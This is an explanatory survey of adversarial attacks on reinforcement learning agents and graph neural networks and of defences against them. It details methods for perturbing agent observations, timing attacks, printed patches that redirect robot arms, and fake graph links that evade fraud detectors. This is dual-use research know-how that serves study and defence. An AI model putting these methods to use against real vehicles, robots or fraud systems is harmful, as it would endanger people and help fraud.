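# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents and graph neural networks, and the defences against them

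## Learning agents, graph networks and the ways to attack them

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning system's inputs, training data or surroundings that makes the system fail. Much of the early work on attacking neural networks targeted image classifiers, which take in one picture and return one label. Attacks on reinforcement learning agents and graph neural networks have since become fields of their own. Reinforcement learning agents learn from rewards to act step by step, for instance to steer a car through traffic. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) notes that an attacker could induce a self-driving car to cause a crash or a traffic jam. Graph neural networks classify things, such as accounts in a payment system, partly by their links to other things. *Adversarial Attacks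 and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from credit scoring, where fraudsters can fake connections to several high-credit customers to evade a fraud detector.

### How an agent learns

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the driving example of Demontis and colleagues, the state includes the positions of the cars and the colour of the traffic lights. The car earns a positive reward when it gets closer to its destination and a negative one when it hits something. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, regardless of how the agent got there.

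A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

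$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

The value of a state includes the value of everything that can follow from it, so an attacker who pushes the agent into a worse state reduces its future reward as well as its present reward.

Real agents rarely have direct access to the state and rely on sensors instead. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a partially observable MDP, in which an agent in state $s$ receives an observation $x$ with probability $O(x|s)$ and must act on that observation.

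In tasks of realistic size, a neural network has to approximate the policy or the Q-function. Three training algorithms recur in the literature on attacks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates $Q$ for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy network directly, in steps small enough that one bad batch of experience should not ruin it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy and a Q-function together and adds a bonus for randomness, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that methods built on Q-values generally suit small sets of discrete actions, such as the buttons of a game, while policy-based methods suit continuous actions, such as steering angles.

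### How a graph network computes

A graph is a set of $N$ nodes with edges between some of them. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ where nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node. The usual task is node classification, in which some nodes have labels and the network must predict the labels of the rest. Papers on attacks often use Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, with only 20 labelled papers per class in the training set.

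Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that most attacks take as their victim, the graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2} \tilde{A} \tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I$$

where $H^{(0)} = X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that the layer learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

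Three nodes are enough to see it work. Take three accounts in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3, and a single feature that equals 1 if someone has complained about the account. Only account 1 has a complaint. With self-links the degrees are 2, 3 and 2, and the layer divides each entry of $\tilde{A}$ by the square root of the two degrees involved:

$$\tilde{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.50&0.41&0\\0.41&0.33&0.41\\0&0.41&0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

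With the weight set to 1, multiplying by the feature column $(1, 0, 0)$ gives $(0.50, 0.41, 0)$. Account 2 now has a nonzero value because of the complaint against its neighbour, account 1. A second identical layer gives $(0.42, 0.34, 0.17)$, so the complaint also affects account 3, which has no link to account 1. $k$ layers collect information from up to $k$ links away. A real GCN has many features and learned weights, but it mixes information between neighbours in the same way.

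### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong although it differs only slightly from one the model gets right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced this weakness to linearity. Suppose a model scores an input by a weighted sum, and an attacker may shift every input value by at most $\epsilon$. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, each by $\epsilon$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. For an image with 150,000 input values, an average weight size of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the score rises by 10.5, although no single value has changed visibly. Neural networks are not linear, but they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

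The resulting attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With $L(\theta, x, y)$ the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with true label $y$, it takes one step uphill:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

To obtain a chosen wrong label $t$, the attacker instead changes the input to reduce the loss for that label, $x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$ (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training the same kind of network on such examples cut the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped (86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), because random shifts mostly cancel out, while an attacker's shifts add up.

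That 17.9% is a score against FGSM, though, and FGSM is a weak opponent. Its designers built it to be fast rather than optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. The iterated form, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

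Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside it to the nearest allowed one. A pixel at 0.50 with a limit of 0.03 can rise to 0.53 in three steps of 0.01 and then stays there, while the attack recomputes the gradient and keeps adjusting the other pixels.

### One formula for attack and defence

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attacker and defender into a single expression:

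$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack: find the allowed change $\delta$ that hurts most. The outer minimisation is adversarial training: find parameters for which even that change does little harm. For an agent, the signs flip because return is something to maximise, and an adversary $\xi$ that acts throughout the episode replaces the single perturbation:

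$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

This is the game that robust adversarial reinforcement learning plays out during training.

If the expected worst-case loss were close to zero, almost no allowed attack could succeed. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers use PGD to approximate it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, but it is not proof, and it does not apply to defences that work by making gradients useless. Their CIFAR-10 model, which classifies small photographs, still kept only 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks.

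In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on breaking the gradients that attacks use. A typical one stalled PGD by placing a clean-up step $g$ with no usable derivative in front of the classifier. Since $g(x)$ is close to $x$ by design, they ran $g$ as normal on the forward pass and treated it as the identity function when computing gradients. With this and two related techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was not broken and kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

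In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat its particular mechanism. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences, most of whose designers had tried to test them adaptively, and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. As late as 2023, almost no proposed defence for graph networks had faced an adaptive attack, according to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), which supplied custom attacks for seven defences. Any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a better attack may exist. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the limit can succeed.

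### The attacker's choices

Most classifications sort attacks by when the attacker acts, how much they know, what they want and what they can tamper with. The official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), uses the same criteria.

On timing, an evasion attack strikes a model that is already trained, while a poisoning attack corrupts what the model learns from. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, cover both with one formula, given here for a set $V_t$ of nodes under attack:

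$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \sum_{u \in V_t} L\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})_u, y_u\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(G')\right)$$

The attacker picks an altered graph $\hat{G}$ from the permitted set $\Phi(G)$. The attack is evasion if the model was trained on the clean graph ($G' = G$) and poisoning if it was trained on the altered one ($G' = \hat{G}$). Poisoning is much harder because the attacker must work out how each candidate change would affect the trained model. A backdoor attack requires changes to both the training data and the test input. In an example from Demontis and colleagues, a car with a poisoned model drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it.

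Evasion and poisoning are hard to separate in attacks on graphs. Node classifiers are commonly trained on the same graph that contains the nodes they will later classify, which is called transductive learning. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argue that pure evasion is unrealistic in this setting because the operator will retrain on the manipulated graph. Their argument does not apply to inductive learning, where the model classifies nodes that were absent during training. Sun and colleagues found few studies of attacks on inductive learning at node level, although such applications are common in practice.

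A white-box attacker knows the whole model and can compute its gradients. A grey-box attacker has the training data but not the model, and typically trains a surrogate, attacks that, and hopes the attack transfers. A black-box attacker can only send queries and watch the responses, and some train a reinforcement learning agent to choose the changes. Definitions of "black-box" vary. Demontis and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who knows nothing at all, while Jin and colleagues also use it for one who can see the graph. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but researchers run them because they show the worst case.

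An attacker may seek any failure or a particular one, but "targeted" means different things in different fields. A targeted attack on an image classifier aims for a chosen wrong label. A targeted attack on an agent aims for a chosen behaviour, such as a collision, while an untargeted one only aims to lower the return. In graph papers, a targeted attack tries to get particular nodes misclassified, and an untargeted one tries to lower accuracy across all the test nodes.

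An attack needs a budget, because without a limit on changes the problem is trivial. For images the budget is a maximum shift per pixel, often 8/256, and a person can check by eye that the picture looks unchanged. Attacks on an agent's observations usually apply the same limit at each time step. In a graph, an edge is either present or absent, so it can't be shifted by 0.007 along the gradient, and the natural budget is the number of altered edges and features. People also can't judge by eye whether a graph of thousands of nodes looks natural. Zügner and colleagues therefore added a statistical test that requires the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of degrees, so that it does not contain an implausible number of well-connected nodes.

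What the attacker can touch depends most on the kind of system.

| Victim | Entry point | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Observation | The reading that reaches the policy, while the world stays as it was | False data from a car's sensor |
| Agent | Action | The command on its way from the policy to the world | A steering angle a few degrees off |
| Agent | Dynamics | The way the world responds, or the state itself | Nearby cars speed up during a lane change |
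| Agent | Reward | The signal the agent learns from | Falsified prices in an energy market |
| Graph | Edges | Links between existing nodes | A fake friendship |
| Graph | Features | The attributes of a node | Reworded text in a profile |
| Graph | Injected nodes | New nodes together with their links | Fake followers |
| Graph | Labels | The answers in the training set | A fraudulent account marked as honest |

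Rewards and labels are normally used only during training, so attacks on them are poisoning attacks. Attackers can use the other entry points during training or afterwards.

### Why one change spreads

Agents and graph networks lack a protection that image classifiers have. A trained image classifier treats each picture separately, so an attacker can make it misjudge picture $i$ only by altering picture $i$.

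An attack on an agent at one step can also reduce its rewards at later steps. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays on a narrow bridge, for up to 1,000 steps, a false observation that makes it step off at step 10 loses it 990 of those rewards. A classifier that mislabels one picture in 1,000 gets only that picture wrong. Schott and colleagues explain that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that moment, whereas a change to the dynamics directly alters the state and everything that follows. An agent can sometimes steer back after a nudge, so the damage depends on how easily the task lets it recover.

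In a graph, the effects of an attack spread along edges. Adding an edge between accounts 1 and 3 in the earlier three-account example makes every degree 3 and changes the first layer's output from $(0.50, 0.41, 0)$ to $(0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$. Account 3's value now includes part of the complaint. Account 2's value also changes, although the attacker touched none of its edges, because its neighbours' degrees changed. Zügner and colleagues use this in what they call an influencer attack, which changes a target node's classification by altering only other nodes. In their example, a fraudster hijacks some accounts to change the verdict on another account that the fraudster does not control. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) applies the approach to sensors, altering the features of a limited number of influencer nodes so that a detector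 misjudges a different node.

Zügner and colleagues found that a few changes were enough to lower these models' accuracy significantly. Before their experiments, they considered it an open question whether links might make the models safer, since a prediction that draws on many nodes could be less affected by a few corrupted ones. In a trained network, the number of layers limits how far a change can travel, so with two layers an altered feature reaches nodes at most two links away. Poisoning removes this limit because all nodes share the same weights. Once the model retrains on an altered graph, a change in one part can shift predictions anywhere.

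## Attacks that alter what an agent observes

An agent chooses its actions from observations, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot. An attacker who can change those observations can mislead the agent without altering its environment or its policy. Wu and colleagues count this among the most extensively studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning. FGSM, which was developed for classifiers, works with little change on a policy network that takes in images, because the network scores actions much as a classifier scores labels.

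### Small shifts in every frame

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested FGSM on agents that played the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, a forerunner of PPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C, which learns a policy and a value function together).

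FGSM needs a true label, but frames of Pong don't come labelled with the right move. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained agent plays well, so they used the agent's preferred action as the label. DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change to the pixels almost never changes its output, and the gradient is zero. To compute the attack on DQN, they turned the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, which has a useful gradient.

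With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 per pixel often cut the agent's return by half or more. That shift is about a quarter of one brightness level on a 256-level scale, so an attacked frame saved as an 8-bit image is identical to the original. An attacker therefore has to change the numbers inside the software, because rounding would remove so small a change to the screen itself.

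"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" also tested attacks that limit the total change to the input instead of the change per pixel. The policy's input is the last four frames at 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so a limit of 0.001 per number is equivalent to a total of about 28. An attacker can use that total to turn about 28 values from black to white. In one Pong frame, the best such change drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point. At equivalent limits, these attacks did the most damage.

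An attacker without access to the victim can compute the perturbations on a surrogate agent trained on the same game. These perturbations transferred to the victim, even though each agent gathers its own training data by playing and the two could have come to rely on quite different features. They did less damage when the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm from the victim's, but in most games they still lowered the return significantly. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable.

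### Choosing the moment

An attacker who changes every frame wastes effort and is more likely to be detected. In Pong, for example, the agent can move either way without hurting its score while the ball is far from the paddle, so changing those frames achieves little.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked an A3C agent playing Pong only when its value function was above a threshold, indicating that it was likely to score soon. This attack was very effective and altered about 120 frames per episode. Altering every tenth frame, whatever the value function, changed about 125 frames but did much less harm. They also found that an attacker can save computation by computing a perturbation only on every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between, with no loss of effect. Random noise was far less effective. It hardly mattered up to a magnitude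 of 0.02, while the FGSM perturbations in these experiments had a size of 0.001.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) timed their attack by how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

If an agent gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.02, the difference is $c = 0.88$, and the attacker pushes the agent towards "down". If all the probabilities are close together, the attacker waits. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. The rule is a heuristic because it uses the agent's confidence to measure how much a step matters. An exact solution would require comparing $2^L$ possible schedules for an episode of $L$ steps.

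Lin and colleagues also introduced the enchanting attack, which tries to lure the agent to a particular state. It uses a model trained to predict the video frames that would follow a given sequence of actions. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state the agent reaches. For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly moving enemies made the video predictions less accurate.

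### Why the worst attack is a reinforcement learning problem

None of these tactics is guaranteed to find the worst possible attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised the problem as a state-adversarial MDP in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. This model adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the agent in state $s$. Usually $B(s)$ contains every reading within $\epsilon$ of the true one. An adversary $\nu$ picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from this set, and the agent acts on it with probabilities $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. The world still moves on from the true state $s$, just as a false GPS reading doesn't change where a car is.

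Suppose now that the policy is fixed, as it is for a trained agent in use. To the attacker, the agent is then just part of the environment. The attacker shows an observation, the agent reacts to it with fixed probabilities, the world changes, and a reward comes out. That is itself an MDP. The states are the same, the attacker's actions are the observations in $B(s)$, the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the transition probabilities are

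$$\hat{T}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, T(s'|s,a)$$

The agent's value under the worst attack obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

It differs from the ordinary equation in that the policy receives $\hat{s}$ instead of $s$, and the attacker chooses $\hat{s}$ to minimise the result. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the worst-case value.

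A single decision, with no discounting, shows what planning adds.

| Action | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker can make the agent take any action by showing it an allowed false observation. An attacker who minimises the immediate reward steers the agent to B, which lowers its return by 1. An attacker who solves the Bellman equation picks the lowest of the returns 10, 9 and 1, and so steers the agent to C, which lowers its return by 9. C looks harmless at the moment of the attack because it gives the same immediate reward as the correct action.

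An attacker with an accurate copy of the agent's Q-function would choose C too, because Q-values include later rewards. But those Q-values assume that nobody interferes again. Suppose the 9 that follows B depends on one more decision, and a second false observation at that point can reduce it to 0. B followed by the second attack then leaves the agent with 0, compared with 1 for C. To find this sequence, attackers have to plan their own later moves as well. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that existing white-box attacks mostly follow local gradients and treat each step as independent of the others.

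Better neural networks would not remove the problem, because even an optimal policy can fail when an adversary alters what the agent observes. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world with a target and some traps, and computed the exact optimal policy as a table, without a neural network. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell made it run into a trap repeatedly.

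### Learning the attack

In a grid world the attacker can solve the Bellman equation directly. For larger tasks, the 2021 paper trains a second neural network as the adversary. At each step this network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$. The attack clips $s + \Delta$ to the allowed range and passes the result to the victim, which acts on it. The attacker trains the adversary with PPO, using the negative of the victim's reward as the adversary's reward. This requires running the victim many times and observing its rewards, but doesn't require its gradients. Later papers call this attack SA-RL.

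SA-RL struggles when observations are large. Against an Atari agent with the input described above, the adversary must choose 28,224 numbers at every step, although the agent has at most 18 actions. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, used this gap to design a cheaper attack, PA-AD. They observed that a false observation matters only through the change it makes to the agent's choice of action. They therefore split the attack between two components:

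- The director learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the agent's choice. For a victim that always takes its top-scoring action, the director simply names an action.
- The actor learns nothing. It uses the victim's gradients to search for an allowed observation that moves the victim as far as possible in the director's direction.

In the earlier example, the director would learn to name C, and the actor would find an image that makes the agent choose it. The director's problem is much smaller because it chooses actions rather than pixels. Sun and colleagues proved that the best possible director, with an actor that solves its search exactly, yields the most damaging attack within the budget. The attack requires white-box access because the actor needs the victim's network.

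On Pong, PA-AD cut a DQN agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, while changing each pixel by at most 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues had done the same to another DQN agent with ten steps of PGD, but with a limit about twenty times larger. On RoadRunner, PA-AD cut the average score from 46,278 to 0. SA-RL, with the same number of training steps, left the Pong agent at 20 and the RoadRunner agent at 43,615, barely below their scores under random noise.

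The results are closer on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make simulated bodies run. The observations there are short lists of numbers. The table gives the average rewards that Sun and colleagues measured for PPO agents over 50 episodes. "Robust Sarsa", an attack from the 2020 paper, first learns a Q-function for the victim and then follows its gradient.

| Task | Numbers per observation | Limit per number | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
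|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the HalfCheetah and Ant agents more or less stop moving and collect a small positive reward. The learned adversaries make them run the wrong way, and the reward turns negative. PA-AD's lead is largest on Ant, which has the longest observations. SA-RL is stronger on HalfCheetah, so PA-AD's optimality proof does not carry over to practical training, where the director is a neural network and the actor's search is approximate.

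These attackers all need either the victim's network or many trial runs with visible rewards. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who needs neither and works from recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the victim. The attacker uses the recordings to build a surrogate policy and a model of the safety constraints, then uses both to search for harmful perturbations. The attacker must still be able to read and rewrite the robot's observations while the robot runs.

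### Steering the agent to a chosen behaviour

An attacker may want the agent to do something more specific than earn a low return. In an example from *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a robot that collects coins loses reward if it stands still, but an attacker may want it to walk into a bomb. An attacker who frames the attack as a reinforcement learning problem can choose a reward for that behaviour, but the reward has to be written as a formula, which is hard for a behaviour such as walking on one leg.

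RAT learns the goal from comparisons instead. A judge watches pairs of short clips and picks the clip in each pair that is closer to the wanted behaviour. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and SAC trains an "intention policy" on the learned reward. The adversary then learns perturbations that make the victim's action probabilities match those of the intention policy, with extra weight on the states that matter most for success. In the main experiments, a script replaced the human judge and supplied 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons per task.

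The victims were SAC agents for Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In eight tests, the attacker tried to make the victim do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. RAT succeeded in 77.5% to 99% of attempts. On the door-locking task it reached 99%, compared with 2% for SA-RL and 10% for PA-AD when both used a learned reward. In another eight tests, the arm had to take an object to the wrong place. Here Bai and colleagues also gave SA-RL the true reward for the attacker's goal, and it beat RAT on two tasks, by 99% to 72.5% for closing a window and 100% to 97.5% for opening a drawer. RAT did better on the other six. PA-AD, though very effective at lowering returns, never exceeded 4.5% in these tests. RAT also worked on Decision Transformers, which learn from recorded episodes, making a simulated cheetah run backwards and a walker stand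 on one foot.

### Printed patches and robot arms

Real-world attackers can seldom access the data inside a robot's software, but they can put a printed pattern where its cameras will see it. Unlike the attacks above, this patch cannot change from step to step, so the attacker cannot time the attack or respond to what the robot does. However, the attacker can choose any colours within the patch, and large, visible changes survive being captured by a camera.

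Most recent work of this kind targets vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models typically learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, but like any agent they act step by step on their observations. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes patches that target the model's internal representations instead of its actions. The patch breaks the match between the image and text representations and pushes the image representation away from its normal value.

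A patch of this type can transfer between quite different robot policies. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a single 25-centimetre square on the FastWAM policy, choosing its colours to disturb the last internal representation before the robot's actions. They then placed it under objects in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for manipulation tasks, and tested it on FastWAM and four other policies that the attack used no information about. Each figure below is the percentage of tasks completed over 400 trials.

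| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (white-box) | 95.5 | 62.3 | 35.3 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 41.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 41.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 49.3 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 24.3 |

A random coloured square reduces FastWAM's successes by a third, so not all of the damage comes from the optimisation. On the other four policies, though, the optimised patch does far more harm than the random one.

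The patch's effect also depends on its position. With the same patch elsewhere on the table, π0 completed 50% to 77% of its tasks. In tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues slid the patch under the second object. The robots then finished 10 of 300 episodes, but they had handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failures. An attacker can therefore choose which object the robot mishandles without computing a new patch.

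A robot's cameras may see an adversarial object only part of the time. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) measured a drop in success of 14.3% to 18.6% when only one camera could see the object, and 31.2% to 39.9% when three could. Wrist cameras were more vulnerable than the overhead camera, probably because the robot relies on them more.

When Liu and colleagues printed their patch, it also disrupted manipulation tasks on a real robot. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a more targeted attack, which uses a natural-looking patch to push the robot towards an action of the attacker's choice whenever the patch is in view. The attacker optimises one patch over many observations so that it carries over to new scenes and tasks, using either the model's gradients or only the actions the model outputs in response to queries.

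Making an agent carry out a different task is harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested a real robot arm that was told to pick up a toy bee, with a patch on the wall meant to make it pick up a watch instead. During optimisation, the attack keeps updating its target actions for the states the robot reaches under the current patch, so it accounts for how the patch changes the robot's path. The arm picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, against 4 of 15 for a simpler attack. With so few trials, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

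## Training agents to withstand altered observations

Adversarial training gives image classifiers some protection, so early defences for agents copied it by attacking the agent's observations during training. When Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in 2020, it badly degraded many of the agents. PPO agents that spent half their training steps under attack scored 174 on the Hopper task when not under attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. Better defences began with an analysis of what an agent can achieve when its observations may be false.

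### No policy is best from every state

In an ordinary MDP, there is always a policy that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist when an optimal adversary alters the observations. Their counterexample has three states in a circle, and in each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The table gives each policy's return under the worst attack.

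| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row is optimal without an attack. Under attack it earns nothing, because the attacker shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in any other state. A policy that chooses actions by tossing a coin ignores the observations, so the attacker can't affect it.

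A policy that was best from every starting state would have to earn at least 50 from state 1 and 100 from states 2 and 3. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay at every step whatever it observes, because the attacker can show it anything. But an agent that always stays earns 0 from state 1, so no policy is best from every state.

The theorem covers memoryless policies, which use only the current observation. It does not rule out a policy that is best on average. If episodes start equally often in each state, always staying averages 66.7, which is better than flipping a coin. But standard algorithms rely on being able to improve a policy in one state without making it worse in another, which is no longer guaranteed under attack.

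### When the ordinary best policy is also robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, reply that such cases are rare. They assume that every observation the attacker may show in a state has the same best action as the true state. The ordinary optimal policy then acts the same with and without the attack, so it loses no reward and is also the best robust policy. The three-state example violates this assumption because states 1 and 2 have different best actions.

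Li and colleagues proved that exceptions can occur only within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best, or where the optimal Q-values jump. If the best action switches from left to right at position 0.50 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the exceptions are the positions from 0.45 to 0.55. The assumption is plausible for an Atari game in which each pixel may change by one brightness level, because the ball still appears in the same place. It is false for the small grid world described earlier, where the attacker shifts the agent's apparent position by a whole cell. The proof also requires a finite set of actions. A simulated runner chooses joint forces on a continuous scale, and the best forces vary a little with every change of posture, so the assumption can't hold exactly. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues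 (2025) recast the assumption as a restriction on the attacker and extended the training method to continuous control, but their theory still assumes finitely many actions.

DQN agents collapse under tiny perturbations even if the ordinary optimum they aim for is robust. Li and colleagues' 2024 paper attributes this to standard training, which keeps the average error of the Q-values small. A network with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in narrow regions, and the paper constructs a case in which such a region lies within $\epsilon$ of almost every state. Its method, CAR-DQN, concentrates on the largest errors instead. For each stored step, CAR-DQN searches for the allowed observation at which the Q-value is furthest from its training target, and it gives more weight to the steps where this error is largest.

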